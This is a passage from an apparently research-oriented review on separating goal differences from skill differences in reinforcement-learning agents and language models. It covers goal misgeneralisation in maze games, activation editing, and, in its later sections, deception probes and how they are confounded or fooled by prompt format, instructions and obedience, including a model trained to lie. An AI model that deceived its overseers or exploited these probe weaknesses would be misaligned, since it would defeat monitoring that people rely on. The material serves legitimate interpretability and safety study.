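| Maze with a line | Yellow colour and line shape | A yellow gem and a red line appeared | Took the gem 89% of the time |
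| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening chests, with two chests per key | Two keys per chest | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

In the last game, only opening a chest earned reward, and each chest used up one key, so half the keys at test were worthless. The agent also occasionally spent the rest of a round trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. This looks like a failure to recognise what a key is, in the same agent that had the misplaced goal.

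To show that the agent had kept its skill, Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately in CoinRun. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck on levels like those it had trained on, and a goal failure when it missed a moved coin but still reached the end. These counts are enough to show that one agent can still play, but not quite enough to match two agents on skill, because they come from different levels. Reaching a coin on a ledge halfway along may take a jump that the route to the end never requires.

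They also tried a formal test on hand-made paths through a grid. The test compares how probable a path is for something heading towards a particular square and for something that reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is in front of it. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square were goal-directed, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so people choosing pairs of real agents can't rely on it.

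"Wall-seeker" is a loose name for the CoinRun agent, whose goal is better described as moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. But the network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on them. Both outputs draw on the same image-processing layers, so a researcher who compared those layers in this agent and in a coin-seeker could pick up a difference in the critics' estimates, which need not match either agent's goal.

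### Making the second agent

A contrast pair also needs an agent that pursues the coin, ideally one with almost the same training. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin, and more frequent random placement helped further. The agents trained at 0% and 2% would make a natural pair, since they share an architecture, a training algorithm and nearly the same training environment.

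The required share depends on the game. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured the threshold in three similar games by mixing ordinary levels with "distinguishing" levels, in which the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour. Agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended goal when the stand-in was a corner of the maze, and about 1% when it was a dish that usually held the cheese.

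Their first theorem shows why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose scores on each level range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always heads for the corner scores perfectly on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible, or 0.01 below if 1% of levels are distinguishing. If training stops once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can therefore end with a corner-seeker whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

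Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed which levels the agent practises on. Regret is the gap between an agent's score and the best achievable score on the same level. Minimax-regret training aims to minimise an agent's worst regret by having an adversary choose levels on which the current agent does badly. An adversary facing a corner-seeker will pick levels with the cheese far from the corner, where the regret is high, so training penalises corner-seeking even if it loses little on average. Their second theorem guarantees that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best score on any mix of levels.

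Practical versions store high-regret levels and replay them, and some also edit the stored levels. In the corner game with 1% distinguishing levels, all these methods produced cheese-seekers, while random sampling produced corner-seekers. That gives a researcher two agents with the same architecture and the same source of levels but different goals. The results were less reliable in the keys-and-chests game. One version had to estimate the best achievable score from the agent's own past results. It did worse than random sampling because the agent rarely got high scores on distinguishing levels by chance.

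Skill is a likely confound in this pair. Earlier researchers promoted regret-based training as a way to make agents more skilful, so the cheese-seeker may navigate better than the corner-seekers. The corner-seekers could still get through a maze, since they scored well on ordinary levels and scored well at reaching the corner on the distinguishing levels. But raw step counts can't show which agent navigates better, because the corner and the cheese are usually at different distances. A fairer comparison would divide the length of each agent's route by the length of the shortest route to its destination, or use only mazes with the cheese in the corner, where both agents have the same destination.

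Two agents' goals can also differ only partly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze fixed, moved the cheese to each possible square, and mapped the cheese positions at which the trained agents succeeded. Agents trained with better methods, or with more levels that distinguish the two goals, succeeded over a larger part of the maze. A supposed cheese-seeker may therefore go for the cheese only in some places, and a researcher should map these before calling the pair a clean contrast.

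### Choosing a pair from hundreds of agents

Another way to get two goals is to train the same agent many times and check which goal each copy learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this with the yellow-line maze in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained over 1,000 agents across their experiments. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and which levels it trains on.

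Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before passing it to the agent, and this erased the line in about half the levels they checked, but the gem in only about a fifth. Some of the original preference for gems may therefore come from mazes where the agent could see the gem but not the line. They switched to small mazes of 5 by 5 squares without dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colours. With these changes, one training run took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

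They tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels and plotted each agent as a dot. The vertical axis shows the agent's preference, measured as the share of levels in which it reached one object before the other. The horizontal axis shows its skill, measured as the average number of steps it took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average and a random one about 96.

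An agent can also step on one object by accident on its way to another, so the researchers measured how often this happens. With a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of levels therefore already shows a full preference.

Suppose five agents choose between a green line and a red line, with the following results (the numbers are invented):

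| Agent | Reaches green line first | Average steps | Suitable partner for agent A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | |
| B | 20% | 4 | Yes, opposite preference and equal skill |
| C | 20% | 30 | No, C has lost much of its skill |
| D | 50% | 4 | No, D has no clear preference |
| E | 79% | 4 | Only as a null test |

Choosing C would be an easy mistake, and some real agents somewhat resembled it. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered a red and a green line to 100 agents trained on a yellow line against a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, with many showing no strong preference. Those that preferred the red line had lost some skill, unlike those that preferred the green line. A pair made by picking one agent at random from each end of the preference scale would therefore probably differ in competence as well as in goal. It would be better to look for a red-preferring agent that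 still moves efficiently, or to use a different pair of objects.

The unusual agents found among 512 trained to reach a white line include examples of good and bad pairs. Agent 439 was the only one to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so it could be paired with almost any capable agent that goes for the line. Agents 410 and 1278 would be a bad pair for isolating a goal difference, because they have similar preferences and different skills. Both had a very high preference for blue lines, but only agent 1278 broke down when it had to choose between red and green lines. Comparing them would still be a useful way to see what a competence difference looks like.

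The average number of steps an agent takes is an imperfect measure of its skill. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent could solve more than half its levels in 4 steps and get stuck in the rest, for an average of 200 and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this. A two-object test is also easier for an agent with no preference, because it can take whichever object is nearer. So it makes sense to compare medians as well, and to repeat the skill test with a single object that both agents pursue.

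Anyone who picks a pair out of hundreds should also test it again on new levels. All the agents faced the same 1,000 levels, so a search for the most extreme agents will favour those that happen to suit those levels. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a preference of 80%, since it is only one or two percentage points with 1,000 levels per agent.

### A different goal or different eyesight?

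Ramanauskas and Şimşek mostly attribute the preferences to the way a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in the red grid, in the green grid or in both. Training rewards all three equally, so which one an agent learns depends on the random seed.

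Which colour grid an agent uses explains why the results changed when a green line replaced the red one. Most agents had preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many preferred the green line to the gem, which looks like a switch from colour to shape. In the green grid, however, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while the gem has the right brightness but the wrong shape. An agent that uses only the red grid will see the gem and may not see the green line at all.

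The explanation leaves some results unaccounted for. Among the agents trained on black backgrounds, preference for green over red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem over the red line, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. Agent-8894 preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as though shape mattered more to it than colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where the line is visible in only one grid, and expected them all to generalise the same way. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly, and the researchers don't know why.

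Whether a green-preferring agent and a red-preferring agent have different goals depends on how we describe them. By the usual behavioural test they do, because each chooses one object over another. But we could equally say that both seek the yellow line they were rewarded for, and that one recognises it by its green light and the other by its red light. They would then share a goal and differ in perception. Their choices fit both descriptions, much as a choice at a fork fits several combinations of planner and reward.

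Whether two agents differ in their goals or in their perception matters when a researcher examines their internals. If they differ in perception, much of the internal difference should lie in the early layers that filter colours, and a researcher who reported it as a representation of the goal would be mistaking a colour filter for one. An agent that seeks coins and one that runs right may differ in perception too.

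An agent that can't see the red line will still step on it first in about 20% of levels, the same rate as for an invisible object. An agent that reaches the green line first in 95% of levels must therefore be detecting the red line and going around it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw preferences above 80% in some agents trained on red lines. These agents seemed to avoid blue and green lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls. Avoidance shows only that the agent detects something there. A stronger test is to reward the agent briefly for the object it usually passes up and see how fast it learns.

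### Agents with different training histories

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave agents different goals by training them on different objects, sometimes on two in turn. The agents move through 8-by-8 mazes. An agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it, and a round ends after 200 steps. The 12 goal objects combine three colours (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

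They first trained 12 agents, one on each object, for 3 million steps. They then made copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. Another 190 agents spent part of their training in a maze that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

Each agent then took 276 tests, one for every pair of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that no goal had used. Each test ran for 100 rounds with the two objects in the maze. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

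The third outcome, reaching neither object, is only a partial check on skill. An agent that can't navigate will often reach nothing, but so will one that pursues neither object, and these agents did not pursue most objects. Suppose two agents both choose crosses over rings three times as often as the reverse, but the first reaches neither in 5% of rounds and the second in 40%. The second may navigate poorly, or it may seldom pursue crosses or rings. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by looking at tests that include the object the agent last trained on. If the second agent still reaches neither object in 40% of those tests, it has probably lost skill.

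Brown and Young wanted to know whether an agent's choices hang together. They gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chooses object X over object Y with probability

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(X) - \text{score}(Y)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the noisy fork. If the agent chooses a cross over a plus 73% of the time and a plus over a ring 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1, the gap between cross and ring is 2, and the agent should choose the cross over the ring 88% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of an agent's tests and predicted the rest. The scores picked the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out tests, leaving out near-ties. Nothing in the training required this, because each stage rewarded the agent for reaching a single object and left its choices between other pairs open.

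So 24 scores summarise an agent's preferences fairly well, and a researcher can choose a pair by searching for two agents whose scores differ sharply on a few objects and then confirming the difference directly. But consistent scores don't show whether a preference comes from a goal or from perception, because an agent whose vision responds strongly to crosses and weakly to rings would have consistent scores too.

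Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, with crosses the strongest feature and black the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses in later tests, while the agent trained on a red diamond mostly went for red things. In the yellow-line maze, the preference was for colour instead. The two groups used different networks and drawings, so which feature of a training object an agent will pursue should be tested rather than assumed.

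Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage interfered with learning the second goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more than before, and valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

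Brown and Young built a small model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. In simplified form, every feature has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training continues until the goal object is worth a fixed amount $T$. If all features are equally easy to learn and the agent never confuses them, the values after a stage of training are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w_{\text{old}}}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

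where $w$ lists the values and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. In words, training makes up whatever value the goal still lacks, and divides it equally between the goal's features.

Suppose $T$ is 2 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1 because it is red, so the second stage adds only the remaining 1, split equally between red and cross.

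| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row reproduces all three effects. The diamond keeps its value, red gets stronger, and the cross ends up at half what it would have been.

The full model also lets features differ in strength and overlap. Across all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear-cut tests, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training and 87.10% for one that used both stages but ignored their order. What an agent has trained on therefore matters much more than the order of its training.

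Early goals can persist through later training, so two agents that finished training on the same goal object may reach it equally well but pursue different things when it is absent. Such a pair could help isolate a goal difference from a competence difference, but someone who uses it as a null test could mistake a real difference for noise.

Researchers can use training history to create a goal difference by training two agents on red diamonds and red crosses in opposite orders, as in the last two rows of the table. Both agents then have had the same amount of training and have had to find the same objects. In the simplified model, the agent that started with the red diamond would choose a black diamond over a black cross about 62% of the time, and the other about 38%. Because this gap is modest, a researcher would need many rounds to confirm it. An agent trained only on a red cross and one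 trained first on a blue diamond would be a poor pair, because the second has had twice as much training and has learned to recognise more things.

Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history. This matters less for their general findings, which average over many combinations of objects. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek got opposite preferences by changing only the seed, so a difference between two individual agents may have nothing to do with their histories. Attributing such a difference to the order of training requires several seeds for each order.

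### Looking inside

No published work appears to compare the activations of agents matched for skill but chosen for their different goals. Interpretability research on game-playing agents has mostly examined one network at a time, as in the best-known study of a cheese-seeking maze agent. *Understanding RL Vision* compared CoinRun models, but it related their interpretability to how well they generalise, so it compared competence rather than goals.

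*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, examined a single agent that collects up to three keys and a gem in a maze. The same channels (grids of activations within a layer) responded to all of these objects, but at different levels. Adding a constant to one whole layer changed the agent's target. The agent took the blue key first in 93% of runs without the constant and the green key first in 94% with the most effective constant, and it still found its way around the maze. If other agents work like this, two agents with different goals may have all the same features at different strengths, and a search for features that only one of them has would miss the difference.

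The closest thing to an internal comparison across goals uses weights instead of activations. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed agents in an open room where the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of rounds and could be anywhere in the rest. Many agents went through distinct phases. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each phase, Elliott and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient, which they interpret as the complexity of the solution. It is lower when the weights can vary more freely without increasing the agent's regret. Across 25 agents, it averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the corner-seeking phase and 329 in the cheese-seeking phase.

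The agents differ in competence as well as in goal, so the rise from 126 to 329 can't be attributed to the new goal alone. The corner-seeker only ever moves up and left, while the cheese-seeker has also learned when to move right and down. The coefficient also fell gradually during the last phase, when the agents' behaviour hardly changed. Internal measures can therefore change with further training even when goal and skill stay the same, and a comparison has to allow for that.

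Brown and Young's agents could support a better-controlled comparison, and their code and data are public. The 96 two-stage agents form 12 families of eight, each trained from copies of a single first-stage network, so comparing agents within a family should cancel more of what they have in common. In the families whose first-stage object was red or black, one of the eight copies trained on the same object a second time. That copy is close to a matched control because it had as much extra training as the others but no new goal. In the family that began with the red diamond, for example, a researcher could compare the copy that moved on to the red cross with the copy that stayed on the red diamond, after checking that both still reach red diamonds equally fast. The copy that moved on has also practiced spotting crosses, so perception may still account for some of the remaining difference.

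## Experiments that keep the network fixed and change only the input

A researcher can rule out differences in stored skill by using a single network and changing only its input. For example, they can move the cheese in a maze and record the network's activations before and after.

The network may still use different parts of what it has learned on the two inputs. Moving the cheese can make the route longer, and then the difference in activations includes extra planning. If a language model gives an honest answer about geography and a dishonest one about chemistry, the comparison mixes honesty with topic. Lying also requires skill at inventing something plausible, which honesty doesn't. Even wording alone can change performance, as it did when Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter.

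Subtracting one recording from the other removes anything they have in common. If an agent seeks cheese in every maze, that goal is present in both recordings, and the subtraction removes it along with the skill. An input pair can then show information the agent uses to pursue the goal, such as the cheese's location. It can show a difference in goals only if the network pursues different goals on the two inputs.

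### A maze agent with two goals

One of the cheese-maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained does pursue different goals. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads towards the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined how this happens inside the 3.5-million-parameter network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

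Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. Always predicting that the agent will reach the cheese is right in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple statistical model was right in 82.4%, using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. So the layout partly determines which goal the agent pursues. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps, although only steps should matter to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the agent's pursuit of it.

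A good contrast pair is two mazes with nearly the same distances, where the agent goes for the cheese in one and the corner in the other. If the mazes are chosen only by where the agent goes, the cheese will usually be closer in the first, so the pair will differ in difficulty as well as in goal. Some pairs with matched distances probably exist, since the distances fail to predict the choice in more than a sixth of mazes.

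Mini and colleagues mostly used a simpler pair, the same maze with the cheese in different places. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the picture of the maze. They looked at these grids and found eleven in which a patch of high activation moved with the cheese.

Such a patch might also respond to the walls, or have no effect on what the agent does. To test this, the researchers ran the agent in one maze while replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the decision square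 changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place.

The 11% suggests that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location. As a control, Mini and colleagues did the same with eleven randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in the agent's move probabilities across 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze has cheese in a random place |
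|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But even when the cheese was in the same place, replacing these channels had a larger effect than replacing random channels. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the agent's moves.

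### Editing the cheese's location

They then edited the activations by hand. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was somewhere else. This worked best near the route to the top right corner and failed in some other places. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, raising the average probability of a step along the route to the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695 in 13-by-13 mazes. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

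Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a second vector from two versions of a maze, one of which had a path reaching further into the top right corner. Adding this one drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

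The cheese vector seems to represent seeing cheese in a particular place. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector did not make the agent keener, as it should have if the vector represented how much the agent wants cheese.

### Is the cheese's location a goal?

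Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels goal representations, which is reasonable if it means that the channels represent where the target is. Replacing them changes the agent's moves, but the same would be true of an agent that avoided cheese, since it would have to track the cheese just as closely. The editing experiment is better evidence that this agent seeks cheese, because it went towards the edited spot and a cheese-avoider would have moved away. Later layers evidently use the location as a destination, and the preference for cheese lies in that use. Comparing the two inputs doesn't isolate the preference, because the same layers process both.

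In follow-up work on the same network, the researcher studied activations nearer the point where it chooses a move. The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The activation of channel 121 in the last convolutional layer differed strongly between the two mazes. Across many random mazes, high activation in this channel correlated with the route to the cheese leading up, and high activation in channel 73 with it leading right.

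When the cheese was in the top right region, as in training, a total activation above 30 in channel 121 meant that the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. This did not hold when the cheese was elsewhere. In a sample of those mazes where the channel was highly active, the agent still went up 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese, because the route up led to the top right corner. When the cheese was in the bottom right corner, modifying the channel's activations raised the share of mazes in which the agent found it from 40% to 52%.

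Someone who had tested only mazes like those in training might have labelled the channel "the cheese is up", but "the corner is up" would have fitted just as well, and "go up" is probably a better label than either. Input pairs for studying goals, like behavioural tests, therefore need to include cases where the possible goals would lead to different actions.

### Mazes of equal difficulty

A researcher can keep difficulty constant by transforming one maze into another. Arghal and colleagues took text mazes they gave to GPT-OSS-20B and reflected them, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the target. Each change preserves the maze's size, wall density and shortest route length. Arghal and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance between the original and transformed mazes, although performance fell steadily as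 maze size or wall density increased.

A maze and its reflection make a good null test, because the agent has the same goal in both. Exchanging the start and the target can also test for a representation of the target's location, which should change when the target moves to the other end of the same route.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether an object that looks like a goal would distract the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the target every time. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. There were few such moves, because about 97% of all its moves were optimal. It would also help to know how many non-optimal moves go in that direction when there is no key.

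Their test with two equally short routes does include mazes without the key as a control. The agent reached the target slightly less often with the key, but slightly more of its moves were optimal. Its routes with and without the key overlapped by 65.6% on average. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the key changed its behaviour, but an agent whose moves vary from run to run would take somewhat different routes anyway. Counting how often the agent crosses the key's square when the key is absent would give a more direct comparison.

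The model's bias toward the key may not reflect a goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. It may also have inferred that there was a door somewhere, since the prompt explained both the key and door symbols.

Probes trained on the model's activations help with this kind of question. A probe built from a small neural network correctly identified the contents of up to 75.7% of squares in 11-by-11 mazes, while a linear probe managed 39.1%. Most of the information was therefore not available along simple directions in activation space, and a comparison of average activations, which finds only directions, could miss it. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right in the maze decoded from its activations, so these errors look more like the result of misperceiving the maze than of pursuing a different goal.

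The results also depend on when a researcher records the activations. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from about 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Comparing one input before reasoning with another after reasoning would mostly show this shift. The causal evidence is weaker than for the cheese agent. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or target had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

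### Directions from contrasting instructions

With language models, researchers usually change the instructions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes a typical pair. One system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) tells the model that it is an honest assistant, and the other tells it that it is a deceptive one. Both are followed by the same unfinished answer, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The researchers use only the activations from the words of the answer, because the label "honest" or "deceptive" in the instructions would reveal which prompt was used. The answer stops before it becomes true or false, so the difference in activations should reflect what the model is about to do.

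The direction is again a difference of averages. Suppose an activation consists of only three numbers and the researcher uses two unfinished facts:

| Fact | Honest instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pluto | (1, 5, 2) | (4, 5, 3) |
| Whales | (3, 1, 2) | (6, 1, 3) |
| Mean | (2, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 3) |

$$v = (5, 3, 3) - (2, 3, 2) = (3, 0, 1)$$

The second number depends only on the topic, and it cancels because both topics appear under both instructions. If the researcher had used the honest instruction only for whales and the deceptive one only for Pluto, the direction would have been (4, 5, 3) − (3, 1, 2) = (1, 4, 1), which mostly reflects the difference in topic.

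To use $v$ as a detector, multiply each number in an activation by the matching number in $v$ and add up the results. The honest mean scores 2×3 + 3×0 + 2×1 = 8 and the deceptive mean scores 18. A new activation of (4, 2, 3) scores 15, which is closer to the deceptive mean's score. To steer the model, add $v$ to its activations, which turns the honest mean into the deceptive one.

Using the same facts in both columns removes the difference in topic, but the instructions still differ. Suppose the third number depends only on whether the word "deceptive" appeared earlier in the text. It differs between the columns as reliably as the first number does, so it ends up in $v$. If the honest instruction also contained the word, as in "never be deceptive", the third number might be 3 in both columns, and the direction would then be (3, 0, 0).

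The direction that best detects a behaviour can also differ from the one that best steers a model towards it. Bajwa and Poesio found that the difference of means was better for steering a model towards deception, while logistic regression, which learns a boundary between the two groups, was better for detecting it. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

Persona vectors apply the difference of means to character traits. In *Persona Matters* (2026), a model answers 20 questions under an instruction that encourages a trait and again under one that elicits its opposite, and the vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers. Because the answers differ, the vector may also capture differences in vocabulary and style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this method to 240 traits, with five pairs of instructions per trait,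 and scores the answers to check that the instructions changed the behaviour.

Another check is to compute the same vector from different contrasts. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) does this by comparing fictional characters who rank high and low on a trait. Directions from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595 when the trait was the same and 0.003 when it differed. So the directions depend on the trait, but each also contains much that is specific to the characters. Averaging over several pairs reduces this character-specific part. A direction from one pair correlated at 0.747 with the average of the other four.

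### How much comes from the wording

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the intended concept. Researchers try to match the prompts on these other features. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, 16 pairs of prompts present the same task as a test or as an ordinary request, with the same style, length and topic. This matching rules out some confounds, but one prompt may still mention a benchmark where the other doesn't, and a direction computed from the pairs could encode that mention without representing anything about being tested.

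*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe can respond to a prompt's format rather than its purpose. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. When a language model rewrote the user requests as benchmark questions, the probe wrongly classified 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format so that format no longer predicted the label, reduced the error to 7.2%. This is the same factorial design used in brain imaging. Part of the improvement may come from an easier test, because the second probe had trained on prompts from the same four collections and may have learned to recognise them.

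A deception probe's performance depends heavily on the instructions in its training data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, started from a probe that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. In each of its training pairs, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person, and the model's answer to both is the same true but unfinished fact. The researchers trained 2,000 variants of this probe on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

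Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the answer. The small effect of the facts suggests that topic mostly cancels. But new instructions change both the kind of deception and the wording, so the 70.6% could come from either. Better evidence comes from seven control pairs of instructions on subjects such as joking and role-play. The scores from probes built on these pairs resembled one another more than they resembled the deception probes' scores, so the deception probes aren't just responding to any unusual instruction.

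The original probe still made mistakes. It flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react when the model is honest in a role that calls for lying. If so, it partly detects whether the model is doing what its instructions imply.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this directly. They had models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They then put both answers after the character's instructions, so that the instructions no longer revealed which answer was true. In another test, the false answer obeyed an instruction and the true one did not. For example, the instruction asks for square brackets and the two answers to 7 + 6 are "[11]"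 and "(13)". The scores below, for three of their probes on Llama 3.3 70B, give the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | False answer obeys, true answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
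| Same instructions, truthful or dishonest answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe, a version of Apollo's, had relied on the instructions. Training the second probe with the same instructions on both sides fixed that, but it still did not separate truth from obedience. von Klinski and colleagues built the third to remove this confound by including questions where only the false answer follows the instructions. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising for that reason, but it also did best on the characters. Other confounds remain, because on Gemma 4 31B an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all their confound tests but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

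Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a probe can measure the wrong thing. In a simple game, a model should report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always lied to rivals. A probe that had learned to read the true number from conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the probe's training data can't determine which of them it reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and it is the same ambiguity as in the example of the coin at the far wall. The low score therefore doesn't establish that the model had hidden the truth.

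A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. It had about twice as many examples and may have read a leftover copy of the number from the prompt, but the number was clearly still present.

### Instructed and trained goals

These instructions give the model a goal through the prompt, so deleting them removes the goal. A goal that comes from training is in the weights, so unless some trigger switches it on and off, it is present with both inputs and cancels out when the two are compared. Researchers therefore often compute a direction from instructed examples and hope that it also works for goals the model has without instructions.

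Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested an intermediate case, in which Llama-3.1-70B had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to. Over the words of the answers, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, and one trained to distinguish types of instructed deception detected only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Yet adding the instructed direction to the spontaneous scenarios raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, compared with 45.9 for the spontaneous direction.

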